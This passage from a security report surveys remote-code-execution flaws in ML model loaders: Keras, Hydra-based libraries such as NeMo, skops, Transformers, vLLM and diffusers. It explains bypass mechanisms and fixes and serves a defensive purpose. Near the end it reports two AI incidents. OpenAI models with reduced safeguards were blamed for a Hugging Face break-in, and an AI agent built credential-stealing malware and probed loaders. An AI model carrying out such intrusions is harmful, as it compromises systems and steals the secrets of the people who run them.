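| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras' download function | Writing files | 3.11.0 | 8.8 (OSV) |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras' function for disabling safe mode | Code execution | 3.11.0 | 8.6 (INCIBE) |
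| CVE-2025-9905 | Bytecode in an HDF5 file | Code execution | 3.11.3 | 7.3 (OSV) |
| CVE-2025-49655 | Pickled data in `TorchModuleWrapper` | Code execution | 3.11.3 | 9.8 (HiddenLayer) |
| CVE-2025-12058 | A path in `StringLookup` | Reading files, sending requests | 3.12.0 | 5.9 (OSV) |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A SavedModel in `TFSMLayer` | Running a hostile graph | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 | High (huntr) |
| CVE-2026-1669 | External storage in HDF5 | Reading files | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 | Not scored by GitLab |
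| CVE-2026-12481 | Bytecode, with safe mode unset | Code execution | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 | 8.8 (OSV) |

### Can safe mode be made reliable?

So far, the bypasses seem to be getting rarer and weaker, at least for people who use `load_model`. This fits better with the maintainers closing in on a small set of harmless objects than with Google's view that the design can't work. If Google were right, researchers should keep finding equally serious bypasses.

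In early 2025, a model file could call any function on the machine. After Keras 3.9.0, it could call only functions from Keras or a companion package, and after 3.11.0, an attack required a real Keras object with a dangerous feature. In GitLab's list for 2026, only the `TFSMLayer` flaw is described as letting a model opened with `load_model` in safe mode run an attacker's code, and the attacker also needed a second model on the victim's disk. Most of the other flaws let attackers read files or crash programs, or affected people who called less common functions.

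Google's argument is also too sweeping. Python can safely read a model description if the loader builds only a fixed set of harmless parts, as XGBoost's does. Keras could offer a mode limited to standard layers that only do arithmetic, and many image and text models would still load.

Keras's current design is hard to secure because it permits every Keras object by default and relies on the risky ones to check safe mode themselves. Whoever adds a layer has to notice that it could be dangerous and write the check correctly. `TorchModuleWrapper` was unsafe in 3.11.0 because it had no check, and again in 3.15.0 because its check didn't handle an unset option. The set of permitted objects also keeps growing, so it may never be small enough to review completely. Approving each layer individually would be safer, because a new layer would stay blocked until someone had examined it.

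Keras' *Serialization utilities* now describes a more modest aim: safe mode is meant to protect against code stored in the model file, and doesn't isolate the model from the user's own Python environment. Read strictly, that aim doesn't cover an attack that only names an installed function, although the maintainers have fixed such attacks anyway. Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* still describes safe mode as limited to the newer format, but that description has been out of date since version 3.11.3 extended safe mode to HDF5.

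The maintainers' capacity is another limit. Nacht (2023), in *Security Policy*, wrote that volunteers maintained Keras as best they could, and asked people reporting flaws to allow 90 days for a fix before any public announcement. The policy didn't mention safe mode or describe what protection users could expect. The person who reported the HDF5 flaw wrote to the project's security address, got no reply, and then contacted the maintainers through GitHub.

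Safe mode is worth leaving on, but a model from an unknown source still needs to be isolated. A program that builds layers from untrusted configurations should also set safe mode explicitly, because it may lack the protection that `load_model` provides.

### Old versions stay in use

Fixes help only people who install them, and many downloads of Keras were still of old versions after 3.9.0 came out. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads from Python's public package index in the three weeks after that release, between 5 and 26 March 2025. Version 3.9.0 was the most popular, followed by two versions from 2023: 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000. No other version of Keras 3 reached 500,000.

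These figures don't show how many people were exposed. Automated systems can download the same package many times a day, and some of them may never open a model from outside their own company. Three weeks is also a short time for everyone to upgrade, and the researchers present the count only as a hint of how slowly people upgrade.

The popularity of Keras 2 is still worrying because its users lack the latest fixes and its safe mode doesn't cover HDF5 files at all. An attacker can therefore use a plain Lambda layer without any of the later bypasses. Moving to Keras 3 can also take real work, since its `load_model` no longer opens SavedModels. Developers often keep an old version to reproduce earlier results or continue sharing models with colleagues.

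## 2025–2026: Configuration files that name Python functions

Like Keras, many smaller libraries let a model file choose which installed code to run. They keep a model's settings, including the names of Python classes, in a plain data format such as JSON or YAML. They look up each name and call whatever they find. Transformers has had flaws of this kind too.

Developers work this way because a research model can have many interchangeable parts. If the configuration names each part, a researcher can replace one by editing a line of text, without changing the program's code.

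### How Hydra turns a name into a call

Hydra, a Python library maintained by Meta, is a common tool for this. It reads an application's settings and can build the objects they describe. Hydra's documentation gives the example of an optimizer, the component that adjusts a model's weights during training:

```
optimizer:
  _target_: my_app.Optimizer
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

The application passes these settings to Hydra's `instantiate` function, which works as follows:

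1. It reads the name in `_target_`.
2. It imports the module `my_app` and finds `Optimizer` in it.
3. It calls `Optimizer` with the remaining settings, `algo` and `lr`, as arguments, and returns the new object.

Python programs call a class to create an object, just as they call a function to run it, and Hydra accepts anything Python can call. In another of its examples, `_target_` is `builtins.len`, Python's function for measuring length, and Hydra returns 3 when given a list of three numbers. This was deliberate, and Hydra's documentation for version 1.0 already listed functions as permitted targets.

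The configuration could equally name a function that starts a program or runs text as code. It also supplies the arguments, which makes Hydra easier to abuse than a Keras Lambda layer, where the first argument is always an array. Hydra builds nested objects too, so a hostile target can appear deep inside a long and otherwise normal configuration.

Hydra is meant for developers who write the configuration for their own programs, and none of this matters in that case. It becomes dangerous when a library takes the configuration from a downloaded model.

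### NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

In January 2026, Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that did this. It had notified the libraries' developers in April 2025, and fixes for all three were out before it published its findings. Popular models on Hugging Face that use these libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times in total.

The first library, NVIDIA's NeMo, is for building AI models, including the company's Parakeet speech-recognition models. A `.nemo` file is a TAR archive containing the weights and a settings file called `model_config.yaml`. When someone loaded the model, NeMo passed those settings to Hydra without checking them, so an attacker's function ran before NeMo started building the model. This happened whether the user opened a local file or gave NeMo the name of a model on Hugging Face.

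The weights in a `.nemo` file can contain pickled data, but Unit 42 expects PyTorch's restricted loading mode to stop that data from running code. The file's settings had no such protection, apparently since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format in January 2026.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives the NeMo flaw a severity score of 7.8 and lists all versions before 2.3.2 as affected. The record classifies the flaw as path traversal but describes it as code injection through a model's metadata. A security team that sorts flaws by category could therefore easily misjudge it.

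Salesforce's Uni2TS is a library for models that forecast trends from past data. It loads weights only from safetensors files, which can't contain code, and reads the settings from `config.json`. Hugging Face's core libraries handle `config.json` safely because they accept only simple values and pass them to a fixed set of classes. Developers who write their own model class can use Hugging Face's `PyTorchModelHubMixin`, which lets them register a function to convert a particular setting before the class receives it. Uni2TS registered a function that passed the setting to Hydra.

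An attacker could therefore run code by editing one entry in `config.json`, without changing the weights. Salesforce's models had hundreds of thousands of downloads, and other people had published adapted versions. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 31 July 2025, but its identifier, CVE-2026-22584, dates from the following year. For months, a company that checked its software only against published CVEs would have had no reason to update.

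FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, converts images into a compact form that AI models can process. It could read its settings from `config.json` or from the header of the safetensors file, which can hold notes about the model, but only as text. FlexTok needed lists, so its developers wrote them as Python text and decoded them with `ast.literal_eval`, which reads simple values such as numbers and lists. It can't run code, though a hostile input can make it exhaust memory. FlexTok then passed the decoded settings straight to Hydra.

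A safetensors file could therefore cause code execution, but only in a program that used FlexTok to load it. The safetensors reader worked as designed and returned text, which FlexTok then treated as instructions. Few people were exposed, since the only FlexTok models on Hugging Face were EPFL's own, which had tens of thousands of downloads.

### How widespread the pattern is

Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws by December 2025. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a scanner that recognises such attacks, so the team had the means to detect them, but it didn't publish how many models it had checked.

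As with custom model code, an attacker could hide a malicious target in a supposedly improved copy of a popular model. According to Unit 42, Hugging Face didn't make this metadata easy to view, although it lists the functions named in pickle files. It also didn't mark NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe.

In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Many projects use Hydra only to manage their own training runs, so using it doesn't by itself make a library vulnerable, but someone would have to check each library to find out. Each library's developers decide what to pass to Hydra, and a small research group may have nobody who considers that a settings file could be used in an attack.

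### Why a list of forbidden names fails

Hydra's developers responded to the findings by adding a blocklist of dangerous functions and a warning in the documentation. Before importing a target, Hydra checks the target's name against the blocklist and blocks the import if the name matches an entry exactly.

A blocklist is weak because a Python function can have many names. When a Python file imports a module, other code can reach that module through the file. For example, a file in NeMo imports `os`, Python's module for operating-system functions, so `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` is the same function as `os.system`, which runs a shell command. A blocklist that contains only `os.system` misses the longer name. Python's standard modules also import one another, which creates many more names, and every library the user installs adds some.

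An allowlist that checks only the start of the name would fail here too, because the long name begins with `nemo`. NeMo therefore checks each target twice. It first searches the whole configuration, including nested parts, and requires each name to start with a permitted package, such as NeMo or PyTorch. It then imports the target and checks whether it is a subclass of an expected class and which module it actually belongs to. In the example, the function belongs to `posix`, Python's built-in module for Unix systems, so NeMo refuses it.

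The second check is stronger because an attacker can choose between many names for a function but can't change where the function came from. But it requires importing the module, which runs the module's code, so NeMo still needs the first check to keep unrelated modules out. NVIDIA's *bridge.utils.instantiate_utils* documents similar code in another of the company's libraries, Megatron Bridge. That code rejects known unsafe names without importing anything. It also ensures that each permitted prefix ends with a dot, because a prefix such as `nemo` would also match an unrelated package called `nemo_tools`.

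Salesforce and the FlexTok developers also chose allowlists. FlexTok's is narrower, listing the individual classes that it will pass to Hydra. This suits a library with few components, but NeMo supports so many models that its developers would have to update such a list constantly. The FlexTok developers also added a warning to load models only from trusted sources.

| Software | What it checks | Main limitation |
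|---|---|---|
| Hydra 1.3.4 | The target's name, against a blocklist | The same function may have another name |
| Hydra 1.4 (release candidate) | The target, against an allowlist from the application | Only a warning if the application supplies no list |
| NeMo | The start of the name, then the imported object | Two researchers report an older setting that avoids the check |
| Uni2TS | The target's module, against an allowlist | Developers have to maintain the list |
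| FlexTok | The target's class, against an allowlist | Developers have to maintain the list |

### Hydra's own CVE

Hydra 1.3.4, released after Unit 42 published its findings, was the first version to include the blocklist. On 21 August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) listed all earlier versions as vulnerable. Chainguard's *CVE-2026-68508* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 7.8.

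As with MLflow's loader module, whether this is a flaw is debatable, because `instantiate` was doing what its documentation described. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) points out that Hydra is not a network service, and that an attack needs another program to pass it an untrusted configuration. The CVE is still useful because it alerts the developers of every library that relies on Hydra, including those Unit 42 never examined.

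However, the record also describes the problem as fixed in 1.3.4, which is misleading. A company that updates will see the warning disappear from its list of known flaws, even though its programs may still pass strangers' settings to Hydra. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* states that attackers can easily get round the blocklist in 1.3.4. It shows no test of its own and repeats the examples Unit 42 gave in January for the unreleased version, so Hydra's developers may have blocked those names since. Even if they have, they warn that the list is incomplete and that version 1.3 is safe only with trusted configurations.

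The more serious repair is an allowlist, which Hydra calls an execution whitelist, introduced in version 1.4. Hydra's *Current breaking changes* describes that version as a release candidate (a near-final test version). Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist*, an earlier draft of the instructions, says the change was made because people sometimes receive configurations bundled with models and other downloads.

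According to Hydra's *Execution whitelist*, the list must come from the application's own code, because an attacker could approve their own target if the configuration supplied the list. An application can permit everything in its own package with an entry such as `my_app.*`, but it must name each function from Python's standard library individually, so nobody can approve all of `os` by accident.

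Hydra blocks some functions even if the application's allowlist includes them. Its *Restricted targets* includes `getattr`, which fetches any attribute of an object by name, because a configuration could use it to reach the internals of the running program, including the allowlist. It also includes `format`, the text method that let hostile chat templates escape Jinja's sandbox. Hydra's developers accept that these rules will block some harmless uses.

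Hydra doesn't restrict what a permitted function does. If an application allows a function that downloads files, the configuration can set the address, much as a Keras model could after version 3.9.0. The developers therefore advise writing narrow functions for configurations to call.

The allowlist is also optional for now. If an application doesn't supply one, version 1.4 prints a warning and falls back on the old blocklist. Version 1.5 will stop with an error instead, unless the application turns the checks off. Someone who loads a model with an unmaintained research library may never benefit, because the library's developers would first have to adopt the new version and write an allowlist.

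### Reports that NeMo's fix is incomplete

Two individual researchers have published pages on Hugging Face reporting a way round NeMo's checks. Neither page cites a confirmation from NVIDIA.

According to *NeMo .nemo restore RCE via legacy top-level target key*, NeMo checks every `_target_` against the allowlist but also reads an older setting, `target`, without the underscores. NeMo writes this setting into every model it saves, to record the model's class. When someone loads the model, NeMo imports that class with its own function and creates an object from it, without checking the allowlist at either step. The researcher reports that the attack worked on version 2.7.3, using NeMo's real loading code with only an unrelated monitoring component replaced.

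This attack seems weaker than the original one. NeMo passes the chosen class only one argument, the configuration, so an attacker can't simply name a function that runs commands and give it a command to run. In the researcher's most damaging test, the class came from a module written for the test, which an attacker would first have to get onto the victim's machine. The two tests with standard Python modules were harmless, since one printed a poem and the other created an empty container object. An attacker would need to find an installed class or module that does something dangerous when loaded this way.

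testamentaria, in *PoC — NeMo setup_model() target-allowlist bypass*, describes the same unchecked setting in a NeMo script for transcribing speech. The sample file names a standard Python class for starting programs. NeMo should import the class and then crash, because the class lacks a function that the script calls next. The researcher couldn't install all of NeMo's dependencies, so they tested the import function and the allowlist separately and worked out the rest by reading the code.

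Both pages identify the same import function, so the gap is probably real, but neither shows that a model file alone can do serious harm through it. For anyone who loads `.nemo` files from strangers, it is safer to assume for now that the allowlist is incomplete.

### skops: when the check and the loader disagree

Unlike NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok, skops was built to protect users against hostile models. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022 as a safer way than pickle to share scikit-learn models, though its developers warned that it was still under development and might have security problems.

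A `.skops` file is a zip archive. Its main part, `schema.json`, describes the model as a tree of *nodes*. Each node is an instruction to the loader, such as to build an object or fetch a method. Skops trusts some types by default. Before loading a file, the user calls `get_untrusted_types`, which lists any other types the file refers to. The user then passes the approved types to the `load` function, which rejects any other untrusted types.

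This design is stricter than Hydra's, but it works only if the loader uses the same names the user approves. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found two kinds of node for which this wasn't true.

The first, CVE-2025-54413, was in `MethodNode`, which fetches a method from an object. Each node contained a module, a class and a method name. Skops showed the user the module and class, but the loader ignored both and used only the unchecked method name. In the researchers' demonstration, the user was asked to approve `builtins.int`, Python's type for whole numbers. The chain of nodes actually started from a legitimate object and followed one internal attribute to the next until it reached functions that run text as code. Malicious chat templates can reach such functions in a similar way when a program renders them without the sandbox.

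The second, CVE-2025-54412, was in `OperatorFuncNode`, which calls functions from Python's `operator` module. That module contains basic operations such as addition, but also `call`, which calls any function it receives. Skops checked the module and function name together, then ignored the module and looked up the function in `operator`. An attacker could write a reassuring module name in front of `call`, so the user would approve a function that didn't exist and skops would use `operator.call` instead.

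Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws, each of which had a severity score of 8.7. The module and class in a `MethodNode` must now match the actual object, and the user also sees the method's name. In an `OperatorFuncNode`, the module must be `operator`. Like NeMo's second check, these fixes compare the file's description with what the loader will use.

The user still has to judge the list. Someone who only wants to try a model may approve everything on it, and even a careful person may not know which scikit-learn or Python internals are dangerous. Before the fix, even an expert couldn't have relied on the list, because it was wrong.

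The third flaw, CVE-2025-54886, bypassed the format. When skops loaded a model to produce a model card, it used its own loader for zip archives but silently switched to joblib for any other file. Joblib uses pickle and runs any code in the file. Because skops checked the file's contents rather than its extension, it would load a pickle file named `model.skops` with joblib. PyTorch's `torch.load` made a similar mistake with TorchScript archives.

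This flaw has a score of 8.4, but it affected fewer people than the others because most users write model cards for their own models. Version 0.13.0 does not use joblib unless the user sets `allow_pickle`.

### Restricting the code that reads the file

In the attacks on Hydra and the first two on skops, the JSON, YAML and safetensors readers correctly returned text and numbers, and the danger came from what the library did next. A plain data format therefore protects users only as far as developers restrict the code that interprets it. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a model file can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever the format.

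A library can keep much of Hydra's convenience without letting a configuration file specify arbitrary functions. For example, its developers could write a short table in which "sgd" stands for one optimizer class and "adam" for another. The configuration would contain only the short name, and an attacker could choose only from the table. However, users would have to wait for someone to add each new component to the library, the same delay that led Hugging Face to allow custom code.

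Users can read NeMo settings, `config.json` and a safetensors header without loading the model, and can search for `_target_` to find the names that Hydra would call. In `.nemo` files, `target` is worth checking too. A name from outside the model's own library is suspicious, but the long NeMo name above shows that a familiar beginning is little evidence that a name is safe. If a stranger's model needs an obscure library to load, running it in isolation is safer than trying to judge every name.

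## 2025–2026: Remote code that ran without the user's consent

Users who leave `trust_remote_code` off expect a library not to run any Python code that comes with a model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported eight flaws that let such code run anyway. Two were in Transformers, three in the serving program vLLM, and three in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio.

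The flag protects users only if the library checks it on every code path that imports a downloaded file. New features in these libraries added more of these paths, and some of them skipped the check or tested the wrong condition.

### CVE-2026-4372: a setting that downloaded code

Language models spend much of their time on *attention*, a calculation that determines how strongly each word affects the others. The Transformers library includes several implementations of attention and, since version 4.50.0 (March 2025), can also download faster ones from Hugging Face as Python packages called *Hub kernels*.

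Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains how an attacker could trigger such a download from `config.json`, which is supposed to hold only settings:

1. Transformers read the file and set the fields it knew, such as the vocabulary size. It then copied every other field onto the object that holds the model's settings in memory, without checking the names.
2. One of those fields could be `_attn_implementation_internal`. The underscore at the start is a Python convention for values that only the library itself should set. This one selects the attention implementation.
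3. Transformers looked at the value. A plain name such as `sdpa` selects an implementation that the user already has. Two names separated by a slash, such as `someone/fast-attention`, looked like a repository of kernels on Hugging Face.
4. It downloaded that repository and imported it as a Python package, which ran the attacker's code.

None of this involved `trust_remote_code`, so the user saw no prompt or warning, even with the flag explicitly set to false. The attacker could also add empty functions to the package with the names Transformers expected, so that the model loaded without an error. Pluto Security's test package read login keys and cloud credentials and contacted an outside server while the model loaded.

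Hugging Face's developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers removed the private field when it saved a model. When it loaded one, it ignored the file's value for the public version of the setting, `attn_implementation`, and used the value from the user's program. But it still accepted the private field from a downloaded file.

The attack worked on Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x if the user had installed `kernels`, an optional package that does the downloading. Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change in 4.56.0, so OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) is too broad in listing every version before 5.3.0 as affected. That range includes releases from years before Hub kernels existed.

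Transformers 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in two ways. It no longer copies the private attention field from a file, or a similar field for *experts*, the interchangeable parts of some large models. It also refuses to load kernels from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official collection, unless the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`.

The first change is a blocklist of two names. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist, though that would be awkward for a library with hundreds of architectures, each with its own settings. The second change matters more because it protects the step that runs the code. If an attacker finds another way to choose a kernel, Transformers will still require the user's consent. Kernels from the official collection need no consent, so users still depend on Hugging Face to keep that collection safe.

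People who used an affected version can search their downloaded `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`. Since Transformers removes the field when saving, its presence in a stranger's model is a strong warning sign. Pluto Security also suggests that companies reject files with unexpected fields that start with an underscore. They would need to make exceptions for fields such as `_name_or_path`, which records where a model came from and appears in many harmless models.

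### Exposure and late warnings

The vulnerable code was in Transformers for 187 days, from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions in that time, roughly 35% of all Transformers downloads. This figure measures exposure rather than victims, because an attack also needed a malicious model, and Pluto Security reports none.

It also needed the `kernels` package, which people downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period, less than 1% as often. These figures, from Pluto Security, suggest that the great majority of installations lacked the package, so the 232 million greatly overstates how many could have run an attacker's code. Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the package is standard on machines with graphics processors, where companies keep valuable credentials.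 It may be right about which machines had the package.

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, whose automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of one from 2024. The researchers then used GitHub to contact Hugging Face, which released the fixed version on 4 March.

The public warning, a CVE, did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the release notes mentioned only "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine kernel repairs, with no severity or explanation, so companies that watch for CVEs had little reason to update quickly. Meanwhile, an attacker could have studied the corrected code, which had been public since 2 March under the title "Fix kernels security issue".

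Almost three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The late warning probably contributed, but many projects also specify an old version and leave it unchanged for years.

Pluto Security rated the flaw critical, at 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8. The lower score seems fair because the attack requires an optional package and someone to load the attacker's model.

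### Models inside models

Some models contain other models. A model that answers questions about photographs may combine a language model with a separate one that processes the image. The library loads the outer model, then loads the inner one with a second call. It must pass that call the user's choice about whether to allow remote code, and Transformers and vLLM both failed to do so correctly.

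LightGlue finds matching points in two photographs of the same scene, using a second model to detect the points. If a user loaded a LightGlue model with `trust_remote_code=False`, Transformers applied that setting to LightGlue itself. For the point detector, according to NVD, it instead used a `trust_remote_code` value from the LightGlue model's own `config.json`. An attacker could therefore set that value to true in the file and run remote code despite the user's setting.

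This flaw is CVE-2026-5241, published on 3 June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.0 and lists 5.5.0 as the fixed version. Users who had updated to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw were therefore still vulnerable to this one. GitLab lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected, while NVD's description mentions only 5.2.0. The true range is probably in between, since Transformers is several years older than LightGlue.

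Users of other products that bundle Transformers have to wait for those products to be updated too. In July, a month after the CVE appeared, Red Hat added security updates for OpenShift AI, its platform for running models, to the NVD record.

vLLM had three flaws of its own in quick succession. The first, CVE-2025-66448, was in the code for reading the configuration of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which combine language and vision. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) explains that this code took the `auto_map` entry for the vision part, downloaded the Python file it pointed to, and ran it without checking the flag. The file could be in a different repository. GitLab describes how an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose configuration pointed to a second repository containing the hostile code. A person who inspected the first repository would find no Python at all. Version 0.11.1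 fixed this.

The second, broader flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until version 0.14.0 fixed it in January 2026. When vLLM started, it went through all of a model's `auto_map` entries to work out which class to use, and imported the Python files they named even if the user had not allowed remote code. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) notes that this code ran before the server accepted any requests. An attacker therefore didn't need access to the server, only a way to influence which model it loaded.

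After both earlier fixes, two of vLLM's model files, one for a Nemotron vision model and one for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, still contained `trust_remote_code=True`. When either file loaded an inner component, it used that fixed value instead of the user's setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reports that the fixes missed these lines because they were in a different part of the program. A developer probably wrote them because the official models needed custom code, but the lines also allowed any altered copy of those models to run its own code without the user's consent.

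Version 0.18.0 fixed this third flaw in March 2026. The flaw has two CVE numbers. OSV lists it as CVE-2026-27893, and Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) reproduces a record from May, CVE-2026-4944, that describes the same two files.

Anyone could have found this flaw with almost no effort by searching vLLM's source code for the fixed value, but a company that searched only its own programs would have missed it because the line was inside the library.

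### diffusers: a check that looked in the wrong place

An image generator needs several components, such as one that processes the prompt and another that turns the model's output into pixels. In diffusers, a *pipeline* is the code that connects them. The library includes many pipelines, and a repository can supply its own as a Python file. Diffusers should run that file only with the user's consent.

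Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, report in *FaceHugger* that diffusers checked for consent in one function and loaded the code in another. The first function read the repository's configuration, checked whether it specified custom code, and stopped if it did and the user hadn't agreed. Otherwise, it downloaded the files. The second function read the configuration again from disk, looked for custom code by its own rules, and imported whatever it found. An attacker only had to make the second function find code that the first had missed.

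The simplest way, CVE-2026-44827, was to name a file `None.py`. Users can specify a custom pipeline for diffusers to use, and the value is `None` if they don't. The first function handled this value correctly and detected no custom code. The second added ".py" to it without checking whether it was set, so diffusers imported `None.py` if the repository contained a file with that name.

The file had to contain a pipeline, but the attacker could base it on a genuine one, so the model would produce normal pictures. The configuration needed no changes, and the only trace was the oddly named file, which someone browsing the repository could notice. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

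Exploiting CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing, because the download function fetched the configuration with one request and the rest of the repository with another. By default, each request fetched the latest version, so an attacker who changed the configuration between the two could get custom code past the check. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. They suggest that the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly change and revert the configuration, and catch a few users by chance.

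That attack would be slow and fairly conspicuous. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, the attacker would need an average of nearly 30 swaps to catch one of them. Anyone who started a download while the altered configuration was in place would get an error message about custom code. A user could also avoid the attack by specifying a commit hash, because both requests would then fetch the same version. For these reasons, the flaw's score of 7.5 seems high.

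A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more ways round the check, which share the number CVE-2026-44513:

- A user could load a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. Diffusers looked for the pipeline's file in the model's repository, didn't find it there, and concluded that there was no custom code.
- If the model was already in a folder on the user's computer, diffusers skipped the download function and with it the check. It still fetched and ran a pipeline from Hugging Face if the user named one.
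- A model in a local folder could also include its own code for one of the components, and diffusers ran that without asking.

In the first two cases, the user had chosen the attacker's repository by name but, without being asked for consent, lost a chance to reconsider. The third case is more troubling because people who downloaded a model to inspect it before loading it lost a protection that less careful users would have had.

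Zaban and Shani describe all these flaws as *time-of-check to time-of-use* errors, in which something changes between a check and the action it was meant to protect, but only the timing attack fits that description. With `None.py`, nothing changes, and the two functions apply different rules to the same files, much as skops showed the user one name and loaded another. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaws better as a group, saying that the check ran at a different point from the loading.

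Hugging Face received Zaban and Shani's report on 19 March 2026. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, moved the check to the step that loads downloaded Python files. The first CVE followed on 14 May, so users waited about two weeks after the release for a public warning, instead of 81 days.

The two researchers also found a timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who have consented to running remote code. Transformers records the commit hash of the configuration it reads and normally uses the same hash for the remaining files. In some cases it doesn't pass the hash to the function that fetches Python code, so that function downloads the latest version. The owner of a trusted repository could briefly add malicious code and then remove it from the history. Transformers warns that it has downloaded new code but runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and specifying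 a commit hash should prevent it.

### Code saved before the user answered

A model repository can include a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`, which replaces the standard way of producing text. In September 2026, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reported that Transformers downloaded this file to its cache before asking the user for consent. If the user refused, Transformers didn't run the file but also didn't delete it.

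This flaw, CVE-2026-80047, is much milder than the others because a Python file does nothing until a program imports it. CERT/CC warns that Transformers might later use the saved copy while loading a model the user does trust. That could matter on a shared server where many people use one cache, but CERT/CC gives no demonstration.

CERT/CC told Hugging Face about the flaw on 4 August. By 1 September, it had received no statement and knew of no patch. It lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected, but with no known patch, 5.8.1 may only be the last version that someone tested. Until there is a fix, users can delete unexpected files from the `modules` folder in the Hugging Face cache.

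### Would one central check end the series?

The flaws that ran code have three kinds of cause, shown in the table.

| Cause | Flaw | Software | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route to the import with no check | CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| | CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM | 0.11.1 | 7.1 |
| | CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM | 0.14.0 | 8.8 |
| The user's answer replaced during a nested load | CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | 5.5.0 | 8.0 |
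| | CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |
| A check too early or in the wrong place | CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| | CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |
| | CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |

An obvious remedy is to put the consent check inside the function that imports downloaded code, so that developers adding features don't have to remember it. Diffusers now does this. The equivalent Transformers function, `get_class_from_dynamic_module`, leaves the check to the code that calls it. In the first two vLLM flaws, vLLM called that function directly without checking for consent. Both attacks would have failed if the function had required proof of consent.

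A check of this kind would have stopped five of the eight flaws, the three in diffusers and those two in vLLM. It would not have stopped the kernel attack, because Transformers imported kernels through a separate package with its own import function. Each such function needs a check, and developers can introduce a new function whenever they add another kind of downloadable code.

The LightGlue flaw and the hardcoded value in vLLM would also have survived. In both, the import function would have checked for the user's consent and received a "yes" that other code had set without the user's authority. To prevent this, the library would have to record the user's decision at the first call and use that record for every nested load.

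Storing the decision centrally is also risky because a model file might change it, as when a Keras model file could turn safe mode off. The library would have to keep the record where no model file can change it, and a program that loads several models would need a separate record for each. A user's consent to custom code from one publisher shouldn't extend to an inner model from another.

Attacks that change the code after the user consents need a different fix, which is to tie the consent to one version of the code. A central check could do this by storing the commit hash with the user's answer.

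These changes are worth making and would probably reduce the number of new flaws considerably, but they would still be checks inside a large library that changes every few weeks. Pluto Security compares the kernel flaw with the one in PyTorch's `weights_only` option, another protective setting that failed to cover a nearby code path. It concludes that companies should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. That is the right assumption for a server that loads models from strangers.

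### Attacks that relied on consent

The reports on these flaws describe demonstrations, not real attacks. The nearest real case was a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which used datasets instead of models. According to Zaban and Shani, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The intruder took control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and spread to other internal systems. OpenAI later said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible and that it had reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

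Attackers can also leave the `trust_remote_code` flag intact and hope that people turn it on. JFrog described a case from 24 November 2026, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. A new account published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose `auto_map` entries pointed to Python files that stole passwords and access keys. If the user set `trust_remote_code=True`, these files ran before Transformers read any weights. The attacker also included malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to escape the sandbox. Neither needed the user's consent, but current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both.

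JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. It collected the agent's secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of its tasks, and posted them on Hugging Face. This accidental leak allowed JFrog to describe the operation in detail. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

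The agent then published nine broken repositories to see how a tokenizer loader would react. Five hours after the first model, the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so a scanner for malicious pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code searched for the folders and database settings of what appears to be a particular model-serving system.

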